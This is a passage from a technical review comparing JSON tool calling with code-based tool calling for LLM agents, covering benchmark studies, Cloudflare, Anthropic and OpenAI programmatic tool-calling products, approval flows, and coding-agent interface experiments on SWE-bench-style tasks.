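| The other 11 | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Five Claude models | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 73.9% | 82.4% |

The three models that did badly with code often wrote a backslash followed by the letter n where a new line should have started, as in `import json\nimport math`. Python treats that as a syntax error. The models probably escaped the line breaks once too often. They send the script as a JSON string in a tool call, where `\n` stands for a line break, but an extra escape leaves those two characters in the script. Patel and colleagues had told the models to use real line breaks, and they don't identify the cause of the mistake.

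Their harness also ended each attempt after the script ran, so no model could read the syntax error and try again. CodeAct would have returned the error to the model, which could probably have fixed it in another turn. The 11 models that wrote valid scripts are therefore better evidence of how code and JSON compare in a working agent. The lower figure is still a useful warning for developers who plan to use GPT-5.4-mini.

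Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, and describe the three failing models as older. GPT-5.4-mini does not fit this explanation, because OpenAI released it in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which both did better with code than with JSON. Something in the training of particular models explains the results better than age does.

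Their summary also reports an improvement of 10.6 points for the GPT-5.6 family. Two of its three models gained that much, while GPT-5.6-Luna gained 4.2. These gains are due in large part to low JSON scores. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, scored 81.9% with JSON, and no GPT-5.6 model scored more than 76.1%. With code, the three GPT-5.6 models scored between 80.3% and 84.1%, so the largest improvements mostly brought new models back to about the level GPT-4o had reached with JSON.

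### What models are used to writing

The simplest BFCL tasks, which need a single call, can be compared with API-Bank. On tasks written by the benchmark's makers, code averaged 89.5% across the 14 models and JSON 86.1%. On similar requests from real users, code averaged 76.3% and JSON 76.6%. There were only 40 tasks of the first kind and 25 of the second, so neither difference means much. When one call is enough, skill in Python seems to give little advantage to models that companies have trained to call tools.

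Habits from training can nevertheless be strong. In pilot runs, *Notation Matters* (2026), a benchmark study of compact alternatives to JSON, asked models to put a tool call in one of these formats inside a labelled text field, and the models largely went back to writing JSON. To avoid this, the final prompts asked for the whole call in the new format and included an example of its layout. The study could not use the model providers' own function-calling services for the comparison because they accept tool calls only as JSON.

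Training can also create a habit of writing code. Wang and colleagues collected 7,139 examples of models solving problems through code actions, then trained Mistral 7B on them together with ordinary conversations. This model solved 32.4% of tasks by writing code when the types of task were not in the training examples, compared with 23.0% for a version trained only on the conversations. The code examples did not improve its use of text actions. It scored 46.2% on a set of simple computer tasks, compared with 47.8% for the version trained only on conversations, and 15.9% on elementary science experiments, compared with 17.0%.

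So the code examples taught this model to act through code, but there is little sign that they made it better at acting in general. The argument that models are more familiar with code than with JSON was reasonable in 2023, when open models had seen plenty of Python and few had been trained on tool calls. Now it depends on each model's recent training and can change with the next release. The argument that code is better because it has loops and variables doesn't depend on familiarity, as long as the model can write a program that runs.

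### Chains, long lists and crowded prompts

Patel and colleagues ran three smaller experiments on situations where code should have a clear advantage. One used 52 tasks that each required a chain of 2 to 20 calls, with each call using the result of the one before. Code scored higher than JSON for six models, the same for one and lower for seven. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% with JSON to 96.2% with code, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 80.8% to 94.2%. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.1% to 40.4%, largely because of its broken line breaks. Some of the other differences amount to a single task.

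Patel and colleagues write in their analysis that all five Claude models and all three GPT-5.6 models did at least as well with code as with JSON in every one of these smaller experiments, but their own figures contradict this. On the chains, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 88.5% with JSON to 73.1% with code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra also did slightly worse with code. The summary reports an 18.8-point advantage for code on chains of 12 or more calls, but no results table separates long chains from short ones. Only ten of the 52 tasks have 13 calls or more, so even a large difference would rest on few examples.

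Code saved time on the chains for 13 of the 14 models. Their attempts with code took between 32% and 96% as long as those with JSON. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with code because it reasoned at length before writing the script.

In another experiment, models had to make many independent calls at once, such as looking up the population of every country on a list. Across 32 tasks that needed 7 to 48 calls each, code matched or beat JSON for 13 of 14 models. Ten of those 13 got everything right in both formats, so the tasks were too easy to show a difference. The main exception was GPT-5, which began to leave out calls when a task needed more than 13 and scored 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with code.

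To find where a stronger model would fail, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 longer lists. With JSON, it made every call in lists of up to 70. At 72 calls it completed 75% of the tasks, and at 100 it completed none. With code, it completed every task at both lengths, because a loop over a hundred items is about as short as a loop over ten, while in JSON the model has to write out all hundred calls one by one.

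This limit seems to be specific to the way Anthropic's models write out parallel calls. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper, after calling it a hard structural limit of JSON tool calling. GPT-5.6-Sol, tested in the same way, made all 100 calls in JSON. Whether or not a model has this limit, JSON takes more tokens than code when there are many calls. At 30 calls, JSON used 3,559 tokens and code used 3,380. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 and code used 3,535. Below about 26 calls, code used more tokens than JSON because the instructions for writing the script take up a fixed amount of space.

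The remaining experiment added irrelevant tools to the prompt, up to 128 in all. Average accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.3% with JSON and rose from 72.6% to 78.1% with code, so JSON stayed ahead. Patel and colleagues present the changes as evidence that code is robust, but most of the rise came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, the three models with the line-break problem. Without them, code accuracy hardly changed, from 78.9% to 79.5%. With only 31 tasks in each condition, the safest conclusion is that the extra tools didn't lower accuracy much with either format.

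### The circle and the square

The most important limitation of this study is that the tools only return the arguments they receive. In BFCL, as Patel and colleagues used it, a function for the circumference of a circle does not calculate the circumference. It returns its arguments, and the scorer checks whether they were the right ones.

One of the chained tasks asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose sides are as long as that circumference. A script that Patel and colleagues reproduce works like this, in shortened form:

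```python
first = geometry_circumference(radius=7)
side = 2 * math.pi * 7
second = geometry_square_perimeter(side=side)
print(first, second)
```

The first line calls the circumference tool and stores the result, which only the final `print` uses. The second line recalculates the circumference with a formula the model had already learned, gets 43.98, and passes that number to the square tool. The output shows one call with a radius of 7 and another with a side of 43.98, so the answer is correct.

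With working tools, a programmer would have written this instead:

```python
side = geometry_circumference(radius=7)
print(geometry_square_perimeter(side=side))
```

This version passes the result of one tool to the next, which is the advantage CodeAct claimed for code. It would fail in the BFCL setting, where a program can be marked correct only if it ignores what the tool returned. The variable `side` would contain a record giving the radius as 7, and the square tool would receive that record as its argument instead of the 43.98 that the scorer checks for.

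A model using JSON is in the same position. It requests the circumference, waits for a reply, and reads that the radius is 7. It then has to calculate 43.98 itself before making the next call. The model learns nothing from the extra turn, so code saved some of its time on the chains by not waiting for useless replies. With real tools, a program would still avoid the extra turn, but only if the model knew in advance how to use the result.

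The chained tasks therefore measure whether a model can write a series of correct calls when it can work out all the intermediate values, as it can with circles. A model cannot work out a customer's account number from a name, or today's exchange rate from a formula, and people most need tools in such cases. Patel and colleagues say the results may not transfer to settings where later calls depend on returned values. They also found that models answered some questions, such as which countries have the largest populations, from memory instead of making the calls. The scorer accepted these answers when they were right.

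This matters less for the long lists. A model can write a hundred independent lookups before any result arrives, so Claude Sonnet 5's missing calls are a real weakness regardless of what the tools return.

### Programs that have to use the results

Apple's *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent has to remove every item costing more than $20 from the cart in a simulated food-delivery app. It first writes a short program that prints the cart. After reading the five items and seeing that the ribeye and the salmon are too expensive, it writes another program that loops over their two IDs and removes them.

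A single program could do the whole job:

```python
for item in show_cart()["items"]:
    if item["price"] > 20:
        remove_from_cart(item["id"])
```

To write code for the $20 rule before seeing a cart, the model must already know that the list is called `items`, that each price is under `price`, and that the price is a number such as 28.99 rather than the text "$28.99". An agent that looks at the cart first can read all this from the output.

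In *Beyond Plain MCP*, independent researcher Rai (2026) measured how much this knowledge helps. Rai built an artificial workplace with 42 tools for tasks such as handling invoices, calendars, chat and customer records. The tools returned data stored in the workplace and could change it. The 119 test tasks included chains of lookups, totals over many invoices, and actions required only if some condition held. A task counted as done only if the workplace ended up in the right state. Rai chose the main comparisons before running the final tests on three open models.

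In the JSON condition, the model saw every result and the descriptions of all 42 tools. In the code condition, it searched for tools and then ran up to three programs per task, an arrangement similar to products that Cloudflare and Anthropic offer. Each tool's description could include a hint listing the names and types of the fields the tool returned. Without the hint, a description of an invoice tool might end in `-> dict | list`, so the model would know only that it would get some kind of structured data.

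| Model | JSON | Code with hints | Code without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

With the hints, all three models did better with code than with JSON, though Gemma's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the hints, Gemma and Nemotron did about 20 points worse with code than with JSON. The hints made little difference for Qwen. It may have guessed the formats well or used one of its three runs to look at the data, but we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

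Rai's main measure of success was a score that subtracts the cost of each attempt:

U = success − 0.01 × (tokens ÷ 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds.

Using 10,000 tokens on an attempt lowers the score by 0.1, as much as a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. Qwen's score rose by 0.364 when it switched from JSON to code with hints. About 0.13 of this came from solving more tasks, and 0.22 from cutting its average use from 26,602 tokens to 4,362. Even without hints, Nemotron used less than a fifth as many tokens with code as with JSON, so a developer who cared mostly about cost might choose code for Nemotron despite the lower success rate.

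Some of the saving came from tool search rather than the format. The model in the code condition could search for the tools it needed, while the JSON prompts described every tool on every turn. In a small test with 2,000 tools, the JSON prompt did not fit in Qwen's context. Rai also ran a fairer comparison, in which a separate small model first picked two or three relevant tools for both formats. Switching from JSON to code, which occasionally fell back on JSON, raised the success rate from 82.4% to 98.3% for Qwen, from 86.6% to 93.3% for Gemma and from 56.3% to 67.2% for Nemotron.

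This is the best evidence among these studies that code helps when tools return useful results, but it is still limited. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and when Rai allowed for this, the improvement in U in the fairer comparison was statistically clear only for Qwen. All three models were compressed and ran with reasoning switched off, and the tools responded instantly.

Rai wrote the hints by hand and refined them on practice tasks. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer declare the format of its results in a field called `outputSchema`, which could give models the same information. Rai did not test whether the declarations real servers provide, if any, are good enough to replace handwritten hints.

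## Programs that call tools in commercial products

In September 2025 Cloudflare, a company that hosts software and protects websites from attack, began offering code actions to developers under the name Code Mode. Anthropic released its own version that November, called programmatic tool calling, and OpenAI released one under the same name in July 2026. All three let a model write a program that calls tools the developer has chosen, and they return only the program's final output to the model.

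The companies promote programs that call tools mainly as a way to use fewer tokens. These programs save tokens by keeping the tools' results out of the model's context, so the model can miss an error in those results that it would otherwise have detected.

### How three companies arrived at it

One of Varda and Pai's arguments in *Code Mode* is that models have seen far more code than tool calls. They compared direct tool calling to giving Shakespeare a month of Mandarin lessons and then asking him for a play in Mandarin. That comparison is too strong for current models, some of which did worse with code when Patel and colleagues tested them. Varda and Pai's other argument holds up better. When one tool's result is the next tool's input, direct tool calling makes the model read the result only to copy it, while a program can pass it along in a variable.

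In a November 2025 article on code execution with MCP, Anthropic gave an example of such copying. A user asks an agent to download the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive and attach it to a record in Salesforce, a customer database. The model reads the whole transcript and then writes it out again in the call to Salesforce. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. In Anthropic's design, each tool becomes a small file of code, and the model opens only the files it needs.

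Anthropic released the feature on 24 November 2025 with *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). It left its trial stage on 17 February 2026. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), published the same day, describes a version for web search in which the model writes code to filter the pages it finds before reading them.

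Three days later Cloudflare applied Code Mode to its own services, which have more than 2,500 endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request). In a second post, *Code Mode*, Carey describes a server that covers all of them with two tools, `search` and `execute`, which each take a program as their argument. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The model's first program searches the list of endpoints for firewall rules and gets ten results. The second looks up what kinds of rule exist, and the third shows that the right protection is already in place. The fourth fetches two current settings, but the published code returns neither, so the model would have to run another program to read them. Even with an interface built for programs, the model reads the result of each short program before writing the next, because the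 next one depends on that result.

OpenAI introduced programmatic tool calling on 9 July 2026, along with a new family of models (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026). The models write the programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The newer GPT-6 models also support it, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

### What happens while a program runs

A developer starts by marking the tools that a program may call. In Code Mode, the software then turns each tool's definition into a function in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type of value everything holds. A tool for looking up expenses might become:

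```typescript
get_expenses(input: { user_id: string, quarter: string }): Promise<Expense[]>
```

This line shows the model that the function takes two pieces of text and returns a list of expenses after a wait. Anthropic's version gives the model Python functions instead.

The model writes a program that uses these functions and sends it as the argument of a single tool call. The program runs in a sandbox until it calls `get_expenses`. As Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains, the program then pauses, and the developer's application receives the tool's name, the arguments and a label for the program that made the call. The application looks up the expenses in its own database and sends them back. The program stores them in a variable and continues. It may pause many times like this. When the program ends, the model receives the printed output and takes its next turn.

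The model doesn't run during these pauses and receives nothing until the program ends. The application receives every call, so it can refuse one or ask a person about it. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* tells developers to check the arguments and permissions of each call themselves, even when the program making the call runs on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI starts every program in a fresh sandbox with no general file storage, no direct network access and no memory of earlier programs. Anthropic's sandbox can keep its state from one program to the next. If a tool takes longer than about four minutes to return a result, the program in Anthropic's sandbox gets a timeout error. Claude typically retries the call, which is fine for a database query but could duplicate a payment that was slow to go through.

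Anthropic doesn't let programs call its tools for operating a screen or a browser, and it rejects images returned by tools that a program calls. If a task depends on what a screen looks like, the model has to request each screenshot itself.

### Twenty people's travel expenses

In Anthropic's main example, a manager asks which members of a team went over their travel budget in the third quarter. The model has tools that list the team, return one person's expenses for a quarter, and give the travel limit for a level of seniority. The team has 20 people with 50 to 100 expenses each. Anthropic puts the total at more than 2,000 lines, slightly above the maximum of 2,000 expenses for a team of that size.

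The model's script fetches the team, then the limits, then everyone's expenses at once. Its last part, slightly shortened, makes the comparison:

```python
exceeded = []
for member, items in zip(team, expenses):
    total = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    limit = budgets[member["level"]]["travel_limit"]
    if total > limit:
        exceeded.append({"name": member["name"],
                         "spent": total, "limit": limit})
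print(json.dumps(exceeded))
```

The model receives two or three names, each with an amount spent and a limit. With direct tool calling, it would receive every expense, which Anthropic puts at more than 50 KB in one place and 200 KB in another, or very roughly 12,000 to 50,000 tokens. The program also adds up the amounts correctly, which a model reading 2,000 lines might not do.

Anthropic also says the program saves at least 19 runs of the model, but this assumes that the model would otherwise request one person's expenses at a time. If it requested everyone's expenses at once, it would need about three runs, compared with two with the program. Most of the saving would then come from the expenses the model doesn't have to read.

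Now suppose the company's expense system records a refund as another line with a positive amount and the word "refund" in its description. Dana, whose limit is $10,000, claimed $9,200 for travel, including $1,800 for a flight that the airline later cancelled and refunded. Dana really spent $7,400, but the script adds the refund to everything else and prints:

```json
[{"name": "Dana", "spent": 11000, "limit": 10000}]
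```

Nothing here suggests a mistake. The model isn't shown the word "refund", or the description, date or amount of any single expense, so it will tell the manager that Dana overspent by $1,000. A model given all the expenses could have noticed the refund, though it might also have missed it.

Dana can complain about a mistake, but if some amounts are in pounds and the script adds them up as dollars, a person who overspent may never appear on the list, and the manager won't know to ask about them. The published script may have a small problem of a similar kind. It adds up everything the expense tool returns and compares the total with a travel limit. This could be right, since Anthropic describes the lines as flights, hotels, meals and receipts, but an employee who also claimed for a new monitor might wrongly appear to have overspent on travel.

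As a precaution, the program could also print every type of expense and every currency in the data, which might come to a dozen words for all 2,000 lines. It could also return all the expenses of each person it flags, at most 300 lines for three people. Similarly, OpenAI's instructions for an example program that calculates a stock shortage require it to return the stock and the demand too, as evidence. These additions take a line or two of code, but the model has to include them before it has seen anything odd.

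Sometimes the purpose is to hide data from the model. Anthropic describes moving customers' email addresses and phone numbers from a spreadsheet into Salesforce without showing them to the model. The software that connects the tools replaces each address and number with a placeholder before the model can see it, and restores the original when another tool needs it. Varda and Pai similarly keep the access keys for outside services out of the sandbox so that generated code can't leak them.

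### What the savings figures measure

The largest savings that these companies advertise do not come from measurements of completed tasks. Anthropic's reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, or 98.7%, comes from the meeting transcript example. Anthropic attributes the saving to loading only the tool definitions that the task needs, and describes no experiment that measured it.

Carey's figure, a fall from 1.17 million tokens to about 1,000, covers nothing but tool definitions. The model still has to write its search programs and read what they return, and those tokens are not in the count. Nor could anyone have run the alternative, since 1.17 million tokens was more than the leading models could take in at once. (The summary on Cloudflare's blog index puts it at over 2 million.)

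Much of this saving comes from searching for tools, which a model that calls tools directly can also do. On the day it released programmatic tool calling, Anthropic released a tool search that shows the model only the tool definitions that match its query. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 before any work begins. With tool search and no programs, accuracy on tests with large collections of tools rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5.

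Cloudflare also advertises a saving of 81%, which Varda, Pai and Gupta attribute in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* to just converting a server's tools into TypeScript functions. The figure seems to come from a single demonstration, described in WorkOS's *Cloudflare* (2025). Two agents, one with Code Mode and one without, had to create an event for every week of January 2026, and both created 31 events, although January has only four or five weeks. Either WorkOS misreports the request, or both agents mistakenly made an event for every day and much of the 81% was saved on events that weren't requested. For a single event, Code Mode saved 32%. The agent without it also put that event a year in the past because it couldn't look up the current date, but a developer could fix that by adding the date to the prompt.

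Anthropic's results for whole tasks are smaller and more useful.

| Workload | Tokens or cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens (43,588 to 27,297) | Not given for the same tasks |
| Web research, two benchmarks | 24% fewer input tokens | Up 11 points on average |
| Project management with 75 tools | 38% fewer billed input tokens | Unchanged |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 8% higher cost | Unchanged |
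| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 tools | Typically 20–40% fewer tokens | Not given |

Customer service is the exception because an agent handling an airline booking or a phone contract usually makes one or two calls per turn. A program then has nothing to loop over and little to filter, so it only adds overhead. OpenAI has published less, but one customer, Rogo, reports in OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it used 21% fewer input tokens for financial research with no loss of quality.

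The accuracy gains in Anthropic's November announcement are modest. Scores rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on retrieving internal knowledge, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA (the announcement says "GIA benchmarks" but links to GAIA), a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Anthropic doesn't say which model it tested or how many times it ran the tests, so some of the gains could be due to chance.

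The evidence from web search is better. Each BrowseComp question has a single answer that is deliberately hard to find. When Anthropic let its models filter search results with code, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%, and Sonnet 4.6's from 33.3% to 46.6%. On DeepsearchQA, where questions have many correct answers and models lose marks for both wrong answers and missing ones, Opus rose from 69.8% to 77.3% and Sonnet from 52.6% to 59.4%. Anthropic reports the average improvement as 11%, but this is in percentage points, and the relative improvement is about 25%. Removing much of a web page can help a model because most of the page is irrelevant to the question, whereas every line of the travel expenses counts towards the answer.

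Using fewer input tokens doesn't always lower the bill. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, filtering made web research cheaper for Sonnet 4.6 and more expensive for Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that the cost depends on how much code the model writes. Providers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, launched at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, a model that writes 500 extra tokens of code has to read 3,000 fewer tokens to break even.

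### When to leave the decision with the model

OpenAI advises developers to start with direct tool calling and then test whether programs do better. It says a program saves little when there is only one call or the results are already small. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* adds that needing several calls is not reason enough to use a program, even if the calls depend on each other. A program that condenses documents can also drop the citations that the final answer needs.

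OpenAI recommends direct calls when each result should influence the model's next decision. A program can choose its next step only by a test that the model wrote earlier, such as whether a total exceeds a limit. Suppose an agent is reading a customer's emails to find out why they left, and the third email mentions a lawsuit. A model reading the emails one by one would probably look into the lawsuit next, but a program that searches them for complaints about price would go on to the fourth email. The model could stop the program after every email, but it would then take as many turns as with direct calls and also have to write a program each time.

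OpenAI was less careful in its launch announcement, which described programs that "choose the next action as work unfolds". The programs can do that, but only by following rules that the model wrote before the work began.

OpenAI also prefers direct calls when the model can't find out the form of a tool's results before writing the program. The travel script works only if each expense has a field called `amount`. If the field is called `total` instead, the Python script stops with an error, which alerts the model. In JavaScript, which OpenAI's programs use, the same mistake can go unnoticed. A missing field has the value `undefined`, adding `undefined` to a number gives `NaN` ("not a number"), and `NaN > 10000` is false. Every employee therefore passes the check, and the program prints an empty list, just as it would if nobody had exceeded the limit.

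Declared types should prevent this, but many declarations cover only a tool's inputs. In the TypeScript that Varda and Pai's software generated for one real server, each function returns an object that may contain anything. OpenAI lets developers describe a tool's results in the `output_schema` field, which can hold the kind of hint that helped the weaker models in Rai's tests.

OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that write data or need approval, to keep a clear boundary around what the user has authorised. A user who approves a direct call can see exactly what will happen, but one who approves a whole program in advance may see only a loop containing `send_email(person, amount)` and can't tell who will get an email, because the program determines the recipients as it runs. OpenAI's programs can instead pause for approval at a particular call if the tool comes from an MCP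 server. The user can then see who will get the email, but this wouldn't help Dana, because an email about overspending by $1,000 looks reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the refund.

Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes how Code Mode handles actions that require a user's approval. When a program reaches such an action, the system records the action and stops the program. Once the user approves, the system runs the same program again from the beginning, using the saved results of earlier calls instead of repeating them. It then carries out the approved action, and the program continues.

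This works only if the program makes the same calls in the same order both times. If a program puts the current time into a request, the request may differ on the second run, and the system then stops the program with an error. Cloudflare provides a function that records such values so they stay the same. If the user refuses, the program ends, but its earlier actions remain in place. A separate rollback command can reverse them if each tool's developer has written a way to do so.

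The saved results can also go out of date. Suppose a program finds on Monday that a flight costs $400, checks that this is under $500 and requests approval to book it. When the user approves on Wednesday, the program runs again with Monday's price, so the check passes even if the flight now costs more than $500. Developers can mark a lookup to run again each time, although Cloudflare intends this for large results that are easy to fetch. If they do this and the booking request includes the price, a change in price will end the program with an error, and the model can decide again.

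## Coding agents with dedicated tools, a shell or a single code tool

A flight price can change while a program waits for approval, but the files of a software project stay the same until somebody edits them. Coding agents therefore work in an unusually calm environment, where researchers can give the same model different interfaces and compare the results. They have mostly studied three:

- Dedicated tools are separate functions for common jobs, such as reading part of a file, searching a project for a word or replacing one passage with another.
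- A shell is a command line, where the agent types commands in a language such as Bash.
- A single code tool accepts a whole program, usually in Python, and returns what the program prints.

Suppose an agent wants to raise a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. With each interface, it might write:

```
Dedicated tool:
  edit_file(path="config.py", old_text="limit = 30", new_text="limit = 60")

Shell:
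  sed -i 's/limit = 30/limit = 60/' config.py

Code tool:
  from pathlib import Path
  p = Path("config.py")
  p.write_text(p.read_text().replace("limit = 30", "limit = 60"))
```

If the file contains `limit=30`, without the spaces, a typical editing tool returns an error because it can't find the old text, but the shell command and the Python program change nothing and raise no error. The editing tool's designer built in the check for a match, while a model using the shell or Python has to write that check itself.

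A shell can run Python, and a code tool can usually run shell commands, so the interfaces differ more in convenience than in what they make possible. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 actions by agents that could use only Python and found that 97 did things that agents with a shell could also do. Dedicated tools lengthen the prompt, which has to describe each one. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) puts the descriptions at about 8,700 tokens for Claude Code's 18 tools and 5,300 for Codex's 21, compared with 240 for a single shell tool.

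### From SWE-agent to a hundred lines of Python

SWE-bench is a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and a copy of the project's repository (its files and their history), and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the files. The patch must then pass tests that the agent hasn't seen.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of computer user and need interfaces designed for them. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, was clumsy with a shell. To change a few lines, it had to rewrite an entire file or write a `sed` command, and neither method showed it the result. SWE-agent's edit command replaced a range of lines, showed the new version and discarded any edit that introduced a serious syntax error.

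SWE-agent's tools clearly helped, but by less than the usual figure of 10.7 percentage points. That figure comes from a subset of 300 problems, of which SWE-agent solved 18.0% and an agent with only a shell solved 7.3%. SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration, and this shell agent's did not. The gap was 7 points when both agents had a demonstration (18.0% and 11.0%) and 9 points when neither did (16.3% and 7.3%).

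Some dedicated tools lowered the agent's score. One version of the search tool showed matches one at a time, as a text editor does for a human. The agent tended to step through every match and solved 12.0% of the problems, compared with 15.7% with no search tool. Removing the edit command, however, lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%, and removing only its syntax check lowered it to 15.0%.

About a year later, the same team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is roughly 100 lines of Python and whose only tool is a shell. The project's PyPI page, *mini-swe-agent*, reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. The team writes that agents with more capable models no longer need much of the special tooling the team built in 2024.

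The 74% score shows that, without dedicated tools, a strong model can solve most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human annotators have checked. The rise to 74% doesn't measure how much those tools help, because both the model and the test had changed since 2024. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models, because a plain shell leaves little room for tool design to affect the score.

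### The same agents with three interfaces

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, by Hong Yang, Yu and Desell, changes an agent's tools while keeping the model and harness constant. The researchers tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each with three sets of tools: the agent's default tools, a shell plus tools for reading and searching, and a single tool called `execute_code`. This last tool ran Python and shell commands and, like CodeAct's interpreter, kept its variables between calls.

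The tasks comprised 93 computations, in areas such as data processing, machine learning and numerical methods, and 100 repairs to existing software. Half of the repairs were in Django and Sphinx and the rest in scientific libraries. Each combination had three runs, for a total of 3,474. Hidden checks scored only the finished work, so a model got no credit for using code.

Pass rates differed by less than three points between interfaces, but costs differed much more. The table compares the code tool with whichever of the other two interfaces was cheaper.

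| Tasks | Agent | Cheaper rival | Cost with code tool | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | Shell | −24.6% | −33.6% | −2.9% |
| Computation | Codex | Shell | −6.7% (not significant) | −15.8% | −2.7% |
| Repairs | Claude Code | Default tools | +14.4% (not significant) | +26.0% | +39.9% |
| Repairs | Codex | Default tools | −19.9% | −24.8% | −0.7% |

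The researchers adjusted the costs for whether the provider happened to have stored the opening part of the prompt from earlier use. Without this adjustment, the two significant savings remain, at 24.4% and 17.8%. These savings are far smaller than the 98% or more that vendors advertise for programs that call outside services, but they were measured on complete tasks.

Claude's saving on computation tasks was also very consistent, with the code tool cheaper on 85 of the 93. The code tool should do well on this kind of work, because a model that has to clean a table or fit a curve will write a program whatever tools it has.

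### Fewer lookups and shorter results

Codex's saving on repairs is more surprising, because repairs involve much more reading and editing. Codex averaged 22.9 tool calls per repair with its default tools and 17.1 with the code tool, because one script could do the work of several calls. In a Sphinx task, for example, the default agent sent three searches at once, while the agent with the code tool put the same three lookups into one program.

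The code tool barely reduced the number of turns. Codex ran the model 18.2 times per repair with the default tools and 18.0 times with the code tool, since the model could already send several calls in one output. Because the model read 24.8% fewer tokens over about the same number of turns, its prompts must have been shorter on average.

One reason is that programs trimmed their output. The typical result was about the same length either way, but the longest results were shorter with the code tool. The 99th percentile was 16,736 characters with the code tool and 40,154 with the default tools, the point at which Codex cuts off a result. In one Django task, a broad search with the default tools matched a lot of unrelated data and reached that limit, while a narrower search with the code tool returned 1,514 characters.

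A result of 40,000 characters is very roughly 10,000 tokens. If it arrives on turn 5 of 18, the model reads it on each of the 13 later turns, which comes to 130,000 tokens.

A program that both combines lookups and trims them might look like this:

```python
import subprocess
for name in ["load_user", "save_user", "UserCache"]:
    found = subprocess.run(["grep", "-rn", name, "src/"],
                           capture_output=True, text=True).stdout.splitlines()
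    print(name, len(found), "matches")
    print("\n".join(found[:10]))
```

The model writes `[:10]` before it has seen any matches, and the line it needs may be the eleventh. A script that added up travel expenses hid Dana's refund in the same way. Here the program also prints the number of matches, which shows whether any were left out, and the model can search the files again if necessary.

A shell command can also trim its output, but the shell was still the most expensive interface for Codex's repairs, costing 4.8% more than the default tools. Removing tools evidently does not save money by itself. Xu and colleagues also found that agents limited to Python used 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than agents with only a shell, and solved a similar share of problems. Models seem to combine and filter operations more readily when they have to write Python, even if they could do the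 same from a shell.

### Awkward edits and expensive failures

Claude Code did not get the same benefit on repairs. With the code tool, it made 30.1 tool calls per run, compared with 27.9 with its default tools, and wrote 39.9% more tokens. Yang, Yu and Desell attribute part of this to how awkward it is to express an edit as a program. The model has to open the file, find the right place, put the new code inside a Python string without damaging its quotation marks or indentation, and write everything back. With an editing tool, the model only has to supply the old text and the new text.

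In support of this, Yang, Yu and Desell found that the extra output grew with the amount of editing, from 2,650 tokens for the half of the repairs with smaller patches to 6,378 for the half with larger ones. But their fitted line implies about 4,000 extra tokens at a patch size of zero, so Claude seems to write more with the code tool even when it has little to edit.

Most of the extra cost came from long runs that failed. For 49 of the 100 repairs, Claude usually succeeded with all three interfaces, and on these the code tool cost only 4.1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude still wrote 44.2% more tokens with the code tool on these repairs, so the tool was awkward to use, but this added little to the cost. On the task with the largest increase, the code tool added $2.33 to the average cost.

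In 2024, SWE-agent's failed runs were also longer than its successful ones, averaging 21 steps against a median of 12. An agent can stop once it has found the fault and submitted a patch, but otherwise it keeps searching.

The paper's summary advises developers to keep Claude's editing tools for repairs. That is reasonable for hard problems, but the advice rests on a cost difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The Codex results are limited because Codex had no setting for turning off its patching tool, so the researchers could only instruct the model not to use it. The model mostly complied. In the 110 sets of logs they checked, the researchers counted 4 uses of the patching tool with the code tool, compared with 344 with the default tools. They also wrote the computation tasks themselves, all in Python, and tested only one model per agent.

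### Editing by name

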